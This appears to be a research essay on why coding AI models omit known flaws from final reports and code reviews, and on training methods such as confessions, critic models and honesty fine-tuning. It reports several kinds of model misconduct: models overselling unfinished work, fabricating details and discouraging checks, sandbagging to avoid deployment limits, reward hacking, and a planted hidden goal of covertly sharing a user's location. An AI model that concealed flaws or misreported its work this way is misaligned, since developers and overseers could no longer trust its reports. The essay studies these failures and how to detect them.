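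In the other test, the model works with faulty data and code that processes it wrongly, for instance by recording bad measurements as 0 instead of discarding them. If the good measurements are 10, 12 and 14, one bad measurement recorded as 0 lowers the average from 12 to 9. The test checks whether the model reports such a result without mentioning the problem. By Anthropic's measurement, Opus 4.8 was the first model that never did this, while Opus 4.5, one of the models Greenblatt complained about, was especially prone to it.

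So there is some evidence of a large improvement, but it comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The summary test also doesn't cover flaws like the one in `page_count`, because that code's only test passes and nothing in the transcript shows a failure. Greenblatt made a more general objection to the system cards for earlier models. He argues that companies improve their models on the measures they have, while the worst behaviour appears on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. As models improve, a fixed set of tests gets further from that limit.

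Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, although it also describes the model as Anthropic's most aligned yet on an automated audit of behaviour. The finding isn't specific to code, but a model that did the same in a final report would leave out doubts the developer needs to know about.

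### Five explanations for the silence

There are at least five plausible explanations for why a model might leave out a flaw. They predict different things, as the table shows.

| Explanation | If somebody asks | In the chain of thought | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded work that looks finished | The model usually admits the flaw | The flaw may appear, often with no reason for omitting it | Better grading, or rewards for disclosure |
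| The model wrote the report without checking | It has to inspect the work before it can answer | No sign of the flaw | Tests before the report |
| The flaw seemed unimportant or outside the request | The model admits it and may defend the choice | The flaw appears, with a remark that it is minor | A request for all known problems |
| The model lost the detail over a long session | It can't answer unless it finds the flaw again | The flaw appears early but not near the end | Shorter sessions, or a running list of problems |
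| The model concealed the flaw deliberately | It denies the flaw or discourages checking | Reasons for hiding it may appear | Checks that don't rely on the model's account |

Greenblatt favours the first explanation. He suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for appearing to succeed, which left them with a collection of habits rather than a deliberate plan to deceive. A comment on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* summarises the older argument behind this, that training can't favour real success over apparent success when the grader can't tell them apart.

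A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a model can't repair a flaw, and that the grader gives 1 point to work that looks correct and 0 if it discovers a hidden flaw. The grader gives c points if the model discloses the flaw. If the grader misses hidden flaws with probability m, silence earns an average of

m × 1 + (1 − m) × 0 = m.

Training favours leaving a flaw out of the report when silence earns a higher average score than disclosure. For example, a model might get 0.5 points for disclosing a flaw, 1 point for hiding one that the grader misses, and 0 for hiding one that the grader catches. If the grader misses 80% of hidden flaws, silence earns 0.8 points on average, so training favours it. If the grader misses only 10%, silence earns 0.1 and disclosure is better. This fits Greenblatt's observation that models tended to skip the parts of a task that were harder to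 do and harder to check, and then not mention having skipped them.

The second explanation fits the user's story about "pre-existing" test failures, since Opus 4.6 rarely checked whether the tests had failed before. It also fits Greenblatt's impression that models avoid testing programs from start to finish. It can't explain the failed setup script, because the model had already received the errors.

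A quick admission doesn't rule this explanation out in other cases, because the model may have worked out the answer only when somebody asked.

Some omissions may come from a narrow reading of the request. Greenblatt asked to see some data, and the model showed him some. The requests used by Morkonda and colleagues didn't name the security weakness that the code was likely to have, so a model might have left security for later. But anyone who asks for working machines would consider a failed setup important, so a narrow reading probably doesn't explain leaving that out.

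Session length seems to matter. Opus 4.6 can handle up to a million tokens of text, but Greenblatt found that it tended to stop early and oversell its work after about 500,000 to 700,000. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it reached its limit of 200,000. He suspects that the model had learned to finish before the software shortened the conversation. The models could usually still say what they had left undone, so in those cases they hadn't forgotten it. Forgetting also can't easily explain the omissions in *MMPCBench*, where the models had just identified the problems in their reasoning for the same response.

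The best evidence for deliberate concealment comes from early versions of Mythos Preview, which went well beyond leaving something out by inventing technical details and discouraging the user from checking. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 readily admitted flaws when asked, which counts against this explanation for those models, though a model could also conceal a flaw only until somebody asks. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company found no attempts to evade oversight, but that doesn't measure how often the model left out ordinary bugs.

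### What the chain of thought can settle

If a model mentions a flaw in its chain of thought just before the final report but leaves it out of the report, it had clearly noticed the flaw and hadn't lost track of it over a long session. The remaining explanations are that the model was rewarded for apparent success, that it judged the flaw unimportant, or that it deliberately concealed it. The wording around the flaw may help to distinguish these explanations. For example, "The last page is missing, but the user only asked for the tests to pass" suggests a narrow reading of the task, while "If I mention the last page, they will reject the change" suggests concealment.

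Greenblatt found that models typically skipped work without stating a reason in their output. When he asked one why it had cited time limits that didn't exist, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He gives this answer little weight because Opus 4.5 probably has too little insight into its own processing to explain its behavior much better than another model could from reading the transcript.

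Even a stated reason may not be the real one, so a researcher would need to test it by changing the conditions. She could start many sessions from the same point, just after the model has noted the error in `page_count`, and vary only the request for the final report. If the model reported the error when asked for all known problems, however small, it had probably treated the error as outside the original request. If it left the error out more often when told that an admission would lead to rejection, this would point towards reward or concealment. She would also need to run the same sessions with the repaired function as a control.

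The chain of thought can also become less informative over time. METR tested a classifier that looks for reward hacking in o3's chains of thought, and the reasoning in the flagged ones closely matched o3's output. But METR warns against simply penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it. In the worst case, the model could learn to leave the incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought while continuing the behaviour. Where the chain of thought now shows that a model knew of a flaw, researchers could then no longer tell whether it had noticed.

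## Can models be trained to report flaws they know about?

If training taught models to leave known flaws out of their reports, a different reward might teach them to report them. Researchers have tried having a judge score a separate report only for its honesty, rewarding models for finding bugs or for grading their own work accurately, and fine-tuning them on admissions of error. The results are encouraging for misbehaviour that the model knows about, but there is much less evidence on ordinary bugs.

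### When the reward ignores disclosure

When training rewards only correct answers, a model that admits its failures may keep or lose that habit. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* with a game in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They started with a small model (1.5 billion parameters) that had learned from examples to admit failed attempts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only solutions, and repeated this stage 20 times with different random seeds.

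The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but they reported between 26% and 90% of their failures. The starting model had reported about 68%, and half of the new models ended above that figure and half below it. When the researchers changed only how the computer split up its calculations, which causes very small rounding differences, the rate varied between 19% and 85%. A developer therefore can't assume that a new version of a model will report its failures as often as the old one just because its test scores are similar.

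The use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", was just as unstable. When no rule determined its use, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use it, all 20 runs followed the rule halfway through training, and 19 still did at the end. Models might also disclose flaws more reliably if training specified when they should.

These experiments can't show whether a model that reported nothing had detected its failure. But Feng and colleagues found that models reported more failures when the researchers inserted the paragraph break that came before such reports in the training examples. Telling the model that its answer was wrong didn't make its reporting more consistent. These models seem to have had trouble starting a report even when they had evidence of a failure.

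An alternative is to reward disclosure directly, but then someone has to check the report against the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an evaluator who credits claimed accomplishments without examining the records rewards the report rather than the work.

### A report scored only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) summarises a method from the paper *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* by Joglekar and colleagues. A confession is a separate report that the model writes after its main answer. Training works as follows:

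1. The model answers a request, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have met, analyses whether it met each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate judge model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
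5. This score affects only the reward for the confession. An admission neither raises nor lowers the reward for the main answer.

According to the ML Safety Newsletter, which the Center for AI Safety publishes, the researchers added confession training 25% of the time.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its chain of thought that the counts might not be exact. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence anyway, which could fool a judge that doesn't count. In its confession, the model marked the word-count instruction as not met.

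For `page_count`, an ideal confession would list "return the right number of pages for any list" as an implicit instruction, mark it as not met, and give a list of 101 items as an example. The judge wouldn't need to know about the error beforehand, because it could check the example. OpenAI can therefore train confessions on ordinary tasks without a list of known violations.

### Why might telling the truth pay?

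The method assumes that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains this with a programming task that the model has a 10% chance of solving properly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on average. But confessing is then easier than denying it, because a model that cheated can usually prove it by pointing to the line that games the tests, while a model that denies it has to fool a judge again.

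If a is the probability that the judge accepts a true admission, and d is the probability that it accepts a false denial, honesty earns more when

a > d.

If a false denial would convince the judge half the time, an admission has to convince it more than half the time for training to favor honesty. That should be easy when the evidence is one line of code.

OpenAI trained a model using a judge that was bad at counting words. The judge scored both the model's main answers and its confessions, in which the model reported its own failures. The model learned to exploit the judge's weakness in its main answers, which scored better with the judge even as a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures. Barak and colleagues think this happened because even a weak judge can confirm a wrong word count once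 the confession points it out.

The incentive to admit a flaw is much weaker when the judge would never have suspected it. Suppose the judge overlooks a subtle flaw 97% of the time and wrongly rejects a correct explanation of it 10% of the time. It would then accept "fully complied" in 97% of cases and the admission in only 90%, so the model would earn more reward on average by hiding the flaw. Christiano and colleagues described this danger in 2021, pointing out that a model can earn full marks by reporting what the judge would conclude. The word-count experiment doesn't rule it out, because a wrong count is as easy to confirm as a missing last page, while many flaws in large systems are hard to confirm.

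### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to induce hacking, scheming, hallucination and violations of instructions. On average across these evaluations, the model misbehaved and did not confess 4.4% of the time.

This doesn't mean that it hid 4.4% of its misbehaviour. The figure is the product of two rates:

P(misbehaves and stays silent) = P(misbehaves) × P(stays silent, given that it misbehaved).

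For example, a model that misbehaves in 50% of cases and stays silent about 8.8% of them would produce the 4.4% figure, and so would one that misbehaves in 5% of cases and stays silent about 88% of them. A developer who wants to know how far to trust a confession needs to know how often the model stays silent when it has misbehaved. The only figure of this kind that OpenAI states in words is that the model confessed to "near 100%" of its word-count failures. The 4.4% also combines very different kinds of misbehaviour, so it isn't a rate for coding tasks or for cheating on tests.

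According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the trained model is much more likely to confess than the default one. Barak and colleagues examined the effect of the training more closely in January 2026, using a newer and somewhat improved training run. They sorted confessions into five categories, ranging from admitting that the bad behaviour broke a particular instruction to claiming that it never happened.

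Training made the model significantly more likely to admit that it had failed an instruction. Part of this improvement came from clear admissions replacing doubts, since the untrained model had often said only that it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model mostly either said so or didn't mention the behaviour.

The effect varied between evaluations, and on one it seemed to be the opposite of what was intended. That evaluation tested for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model had read that the company wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it did so to avoid scoring above 50%. A coding model could make a similar partial confession by admitting that it skipped a test but not that it expected the test to fail.

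Barak and colleagues also compared how well a second model could monitor the first using its confession or its chain of thought. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some cases the confession helped. The comparison wasn't ideal, because some of the tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, not whether the model had done anything wrong.

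Confessions worked even when the model wrote no chain of thought, so they might remain useful if future models reason in ways that people can't read. But a confession has a fixed structure and may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about, and a chain of thought could reveal those problems.

### Would a model confess an ordinary bug?

Almost all of the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. (The ML Safety Newsletter attributes all the misses to these causes, which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's own claim.) This is reassuring about deception but less so about code review, since many bugs are mistakes the model hasn't noticed.

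In case (a) of the `page_count` example, nothing in the model marks the error, so the model could list correct pagination as an instruction and honestly report that it had complied. In case (d), the error appears in the chain of thought. This case is the most similar to the letter with the wrong word counts, so a confession would probably include the error.

Case (c) is less clear, because the request for a confession makes the model go through its instructions one by one, and it might find the error only during that review.

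In case (b), it matters that the model writes the confession in the same conversation, where it can still use its activations from writing the code. Barak and colleagues suggest that this could improve confessions, but they hadn't yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. Staying in the same conversation also allows self-attribution bias, which confession training might or might not remove.

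*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) defines an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgement at the time of reporting. A flaw that the model hasn't noticed can't cause an honesty bug. The report "Added pagination. All tests pass." isn't one either, even if the model has just noted the missing page, because neither sentence claims that the function is correct.

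A confession makes this kind of omission harder, because it requires a verdict on every instruction in the list. If the model writes "fully complied" next to "works for lists of any length", somebody can check that claim against its chain of thought. But the model also writes the list, so it could leave that instruction out.

### Training a reviewer on planted bugs

Another option is to train the reviewer. CriticGPT, an early example from OpenAI, was a model from the GPT-4 family that reviewed short pieces of Python. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how contractors created most of its training data by planting bugs:

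1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts.
2. The same contractor compared several critiques of the altered code and rated them.
3. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

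Planting bugs partly solves the problem of a fallible checker, because the contractor who inserted a bug knows what the critique should mention. Versions of the critic trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

People preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in over 80% on code with planted bugs. The human critics were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who took about 50 minutes per task. A person had already caught the naturally occurring errors, so they were probably easier to find than the errors that people miss.

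CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone.

Some of CriticGPT's skill carried over to other tasks. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, but they suggest that it could direct people to flaws they would otherwise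 miss.

CriticGPT couldn't look at other files, and its developers didn't know what balance between missed bugs and false claims would be best. OpenAI's later Codex reviewer can read the rest of the project, and its developers chose to accept more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### How much should a reviewer earn for a bug?

A badly chosen reward can train a reviewer to approve code that it could have shown to be wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to read a Python function and answer either CORRECT or BUGGY. A model that answered BUGGY had to supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program checked the counterexample and gave the model r points if it worked and nothing if it didn't. Answering CORRECT always earned b points, even when the function was wrong, to represent bugs that a test suite misses.

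If the model finds a valid counterexample with probability p whenever it tries, an attempt earns p × r on average. On a buggy function, reporting the bug therefore pays better than a false CORRECT when

p × r / b > 1.

One of the two coding models had a p of 0.735 before this training. If CORRECT earned 1 point, a valid counterexample would have to earn more than about 1.36 points (1 / 0.735).

This rule predicted the results fairly well in tests on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model giving the false verdict nearly every time, but many runs below it did. Others below it recovered because training improved the model's counterexamples fast enough to make honest attempts worthwhile.

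Increasing the reward further eventually made the models worse reviewers. At twice the threshold, both coding models accepted about as many correct programs as they had before training. At three times the threshold, they called about half of the correct programs buggy, even though no counterexample could succeed on those programs. The training updates that made the models more likely to answer BUGGY for flawed programs had also made them more likely to give that answer for correct ones. So a company that trains its reviewer with a large reward for finding bugs can lower the miss rate and still end up with a reviewer that developers ignore because it flags too many correct programs.

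In one of the logic tasks, the researchers also fitted a probe before reinforcement learning began. After a model had collapsed into giving the false verdict, the probe could still read the right answer from the model's activations, so the reward had changed what the model reported without removing the information. The experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters and did not involve code, but it shows how training could turn a flaw that a model would have reported into case (b) or (c).

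### Rewarding an author for grading its own work

Training can also reward a model for assessing its own work accurately. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Without such training, their model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find the flaws.

The verifier gives each proof a score s, which is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The generator writes a proof and then an evaluation of it, including its own score s′. As long as the response has the right format, its reward is

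R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where m is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the evaluation, including whether the problems it describes really exist. If m is 1, the main possibilities are as follows.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't repair its proof therefore gets a higher reward for admitting the flaw than for claiming success. A correct proof still gets a much higher reward than an admitted flaw, so writing a flawed proof just to confess it would lower the generator's reward.

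The factor m comes from another check, called meta-verification. Without it, a model could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. When the researchers added this check to the verifier's own training, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

The trained generator became fairly good at judging its own proofs. When it wrote 32 proofs for a problem and chose one by its own scores, the chosen proof was significantly better than the average. That comparison relied on the researchers' own verifier, so the evidence isn't fully independent. On competition problems that the generator couldn't completely solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs.

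The second row of the table shows a weakness in the reward. If the verifier overlooks a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a generator that noticed the flaw and gave itself 0 would earn at most 0.76, but it would earn 1 by not reporting the flaw. The reward favours honesty only where the verifier is right, which is the problem Friedl and colleagues analysed. The problem would probably be more serious for code in a large project than for short functions with good tests.

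### Does trained honesty carry over to new faults?

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) give the clearest evidence that models can be trained to report flaws they know about. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a factual question, correctly in half and wrongly in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model told the truth.

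Next, the researchers gave the model four longer tasks, each with a hidden goal. In one, it had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address, and its instructions told it to keep this goal confidential. When they asked directly about a hidden goal, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted having one. The fine-tuned model admitted it almost every time, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of the cases where none existed. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original.

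Training the model to admit small factual errors therefore also made it more likely to admit a very different kind of fault, a hidden goal. But the goal was always written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to be willing to disclose it. The experiment didn't test bugs in code, which a model may have to find before it can report them. After fine-tuning, the model was also just as likely as before to carry out its hidden goal.

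Li and colleagues found that the transfer largely depended on the model learning to admit mistakes it made itself. When the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed none of the details of its hidden goals.

The admissions also had to match what the model believed. The researchers collected hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer each time. Most of the transfer disappeared when they trained it to call those answers false, which was accurate but contradicted its apparent belief, and much of it returned when they trained it to say they were correct.

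This could be a problem for a training set of buggy programs. If the model has to admit a flaw in every program that failed a test, the set will include many bugs it never noticed, and admitting those isn't honest in the sense of reporting what it believes. Selecting flaws that the model had already mentioned in its chain of thought might work better, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

As a side effect, the fine-tuning reduced how often the model followed the system's instruction over a conflicting one from the user, from 72% to 61%. To avoid such effects, the researchers also tried leaving the working model unchanged and questioning the fine-tuned model about the working model's transcripts. The fine-tuned model still detected most hidden goals, but it recovered fewer details and could be misled by an innocent-sounding cover story. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another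 solution, which is to train a small set of extra weights for honest reporting. These weights are switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training them can't change that answer.

Confessions can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes tests on 14 models with implanted quirks. How often the models confessed varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession that matched none of the implanted quirks, and its details came largely from the question.

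## Does the same training give the generator and the reviewer the same awareness?

When a company uses one model both to write code and to review it, the two roles draw on the same training. This could help the reviewer to recognise the generator's flaws, or it could leave both roles with the same gaps. Three different things might be common to them:

- **Shared knowledge.** The reviewer can recognise any flaw that the generator could have recognised.
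- **Shared blind spots.** Neither role recognises the flaw, because nothing in training taught the model to see it.
- **Shared silence.** Both roles recognise the flaw and neither reports it.

If the model has a blind spot for the error in `page_count`, both the generator and the reviewer will treat `total // size` as the correct page count. If the model notices the error in both roles but doesn't report it, neither the generator's report nor the reviewer's comments will mention the missing page. The developer sees a clean review either way. But a different model might help with a blind spot, while new instructions or a new reward might be enough to get the same model to report the errors it notices.

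One model can show all three, each for different flaws, so the question has no single answer for a given model.

### Same weights, different text

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. They stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations depend on the weights and on everything in the session so far. If W stands for the weights, the activations at a token are

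h = f(W, text up to and including that token).

The generator and the reviewer have the same f and W but process different text. The generator's session includes its chain of thought and the results of its test runs, while the reviewer in OpenAI's guide starts from the diff. So the two sessions produce different activations even at the same `//` in the same line. If the preceding text were identical, the activations would be too, apart from tiny rounding differences.

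The weights give the reviewer the ability to work out that 101 // 10 loses an item, but not the knowledge that the generator has already done so. The reviewer has to rediscover the problem, which is easy for `page_count` but can be hard in a larger project. Suppose the generator ran a program 20 times and saw it fail once, because an outside service had returned an empty list. An equally capable reviewer could find this, but only if it decided to run the program often enough.

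A reviewer in a separate session also has the advantage of starting without the generator's assumptions. If the generator assumed early on that the last page of a list is always full, that assumption stays in its context and may influence everything it writes afterwards. The reviewer may still make the same assumption, because it has the same weights.

### The case for a reviewer from the same model

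The best argument for using the same model is that the reviewer will be as capable as the generator. A weaker reviewer may not be able to follow a complicated change, and the problem grows if the company improves only the generator. Trębacz and colleagues expect the "raw intelligence" of Codex's generator and reviewer to increase in parallel because both are the same model.

A reviewer that is only as able as the generator can still catch its mistakes, because checking code is often easier than writing it. A correct `page_count` has to work for every list, but a single list of 101 items is enough to show that the flawed version is wrong. In a large project, the generator may have to search through many possible designs, while the reviewer only needs a specific suspicion and a way to test it. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious issues with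 a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used.

The reviewer can also gather evidence that the generator never had. When Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole project and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than with the diff alone. For example, a reviewer can check `page_count` by running it on 101 items, even if it is no better at arithmetic than the generator.

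Some evidence also suggests that the generator and the reviewer share knowledge. In *Broken by Default*, models recognised most of the proven overflows in their own programs once asked to review them, although the test included no sound code.

How much easier checking is depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures the benefit by what it calls verifier gain:

gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

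If a model gets 60% of its answers right, and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Across 37 models, the gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions. A finished Sudoku is easy to check against the rules, but checking a fact takes about the same knowledge as stating it.

None of the tasks involved code, but programming includes both kinds of problem. The missing page is like the Sudoku, since a reviewer can test it against a plain rule. A mistake about the date format another company's service uses is more like the factual questions. If the generator never learned the format, a reviewer with the same weights didn't either and would have to look it up.

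Strong reasoning models may have gained so little from checking their own answers because they had already checked them while writing. The researchers found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A coding agent that rereads its diff and runs the tests has done a similar check. The flaws left for the reviewer are mostly those that this check missed, and a second check by the same model may well miss them again.

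### Do models make the same mistakes?

If models from different companies made unrelated mistakes, a team could avoid shared blind spots by using one company's model to write code and another's to review it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

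On one set of questions, with 71 models and three wrong choices per question, two models' wrong answers matched about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another set, with 349 models and mostly nine wrong choices per question, they matched 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed slightly more. After allowing for accuracy, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to agreement on the set with 71 models. It added about 7 on the larger set, after also allowing for features such as the model's underlying design. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related. Choosing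 a reviewer from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that it will have different blind spots.

These questions had only a few possible answers, and the researchers' third test concerned job applications. Code can be wrong in far more ways, so two models might fail differently more often. Two studies from 2026 tested models as generators of programs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They compared which tests each pair of programs failed. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, chance alone would give them

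F₁ × F₂ / T

failures in common. Two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share about 1.2 failures. If they share 5, they probably have a mistake in common, or the same few tests are much harder than the rest.

Programs by different models failed together much more often than they would by chance, and programs by the same model did so more often still. The researchers also worked out how much this limits the benefit of letting three programs vote on each answer. When all three came from one model, voting achieved 27% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When they came from at least two models, it achieved 44%.

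The overlap score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a program should handle, such as a list that doesn't fill its last page. Part of this rise occurs because the score depends on the number of tests. Two programs with identical failures would score 3 on the 10 ordinary tests and about 4.4 on 21 edge cases, roughly the average number per problem. Even allowing for this, the overlap looks somewhat greater on edge cases, which is unwelcome because they are where a reviewer is most useful.

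Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar ones. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. Kim and colleagues checked whether two models gave the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same test. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models. It is too early to predict from either result whether the blind spots of future coding models will become more alike.

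### A circle that is too large

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gives a clear example of a shared mistake. The researchers repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program. They replaced the people with coding agents running models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 69 programs the agents wrote, 48 passed an initial set of 200 tests, and the researchers ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

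At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

A circle centred at (2, 0) with a radius of 2 contains the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the permitted radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

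The mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three programming languages. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%).

The overlap may have causes other than shared training data. Programs written by people in the 1986 experiment also failed together far more often than chance would predict, and geometry was prominent among their common faults. Some problems may make a particular mistake likely, whoever writes the code. Other mistakes start in the task description. The description of the missile program was ambiguous about how to compare angles in two parts, and some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs differed from the reference solution there. A reviewer from any company could interpret the description the same way if it works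 from the same text.

However, all 11 of the Codex programs that passed the initial tests ran on the million inputs without a failure. So at least some models could handle the geometry, and one of them might have been a useful reviewer for the others.

That is still a guess, because neither study asked a model to review code. A model that writes the wrong circle formula may recognise the mistake when it reads the code, just as a model can choose the better of two drafts even if it can't reliably write one that good. Correlated errors among generators make shared blind spots among reviewers more likely, but don't show how common those blind spots are.

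### When familiar code looks correct

A reviewer that shares the generator's preferences could accept a flaw that it has the knowledge to find. If a model tends to solve a problem in a certain way, the same solution may look natural to it in somebody else's code.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* found a similar pattern outside programming. The more similar two models' solutions were in wording and content, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. Training for reasoning strengthened the pattern in two families of Qwen models, making them more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at checking answers from other families.

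Kim and colleagues show a simple version of this by using one model, the judge, as the answer key for marking other models. Whenever the judge and another model made the same mistake, the wrong answer counted as correct. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. A model that marked its own answers this way would always give itself full marks.

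A hurried review can be little more than a comparison of the code with what the reviewer would have written, though real reviewers usually do more. A model that would itself have used `total // size` may accept the familiar expression without checking it.

Unlike self-attribution bias, this preference would probably survive a move to a new session, because the weights stay the same.

### Two roles, two rewards

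The generator and the reviewer may also behave differently because training rewards them for different things. During Codex's training, automated checks look for errors in the code it writes. According to Trębacz and colleagues, false alarms are acceptable in these checks because the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible. The checks may also have extra information about the task. A reviewer that developers use has to infer what they intended and avoid false alarms, so OpenAI trains this kind of review as a separate task.

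An invented example shows how this can silence a reviewer that has noticed a flaw. Say that a model thinks there is a 40% chance that `page_count` drops the last page. Catching the error would save 10 units of cost, checking the comment would take the developer 2 units, and a false alarm would cost 5. By the formula that Trębacz and colleagues use, the comment is worth

0.4 × 10 − 2 − 0.6 × 5 = −1,

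so the reviewer should keep it back. In a training check, no developer has to read the comment, and a false alarm might cost only 1 unit. The same suspicion is then worth

0.4 × 10 − 0 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4,

and the check should flag the function. The model's information about the flaw is the same in both roles, but only one of them reports it.

The instructions also affect how many issues a reviewer reports, which Trębacz and colleagues describe as the most basic setting they want to control. When GPT-5 is told to list every possible issue, it lists many, with high recall and low precision. It reports fewer issues and is right more often if it is told to report only serious bugs that the developer would surely fix.

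A case in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) suggests that this filter can remove important findings. Caridad works for Greptile, which sells AI code review. The main claim rests on Greptile's own data, and the company has based a feature on that claim. But the example is informative whether or not the claim is true.

GPT-5.5 reviewed a change to an open-source project with OpenAI's review command. A summary of its reasoning listed two key issues. One was a possible deadlock, in which two processes wait for each other and neither can continue. The other concerned the naming of database constraints. The published review included only the naming issue. After Caridad added instructions to be thorough, the model reported both issues and gave the deadlock higher priority.

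This is case (d) in the reviewer's role, since the model put the flaw into words and then left it out of the output. Caridad blames habits from training combined with OpenAI's instructions, which tell the model to report only what the author would fix. One trace can't show how often this happens. The added instructions may also have changed more than the model's willingness to report, because the model spent a larger part of its reasoning on the deadlock the second time.

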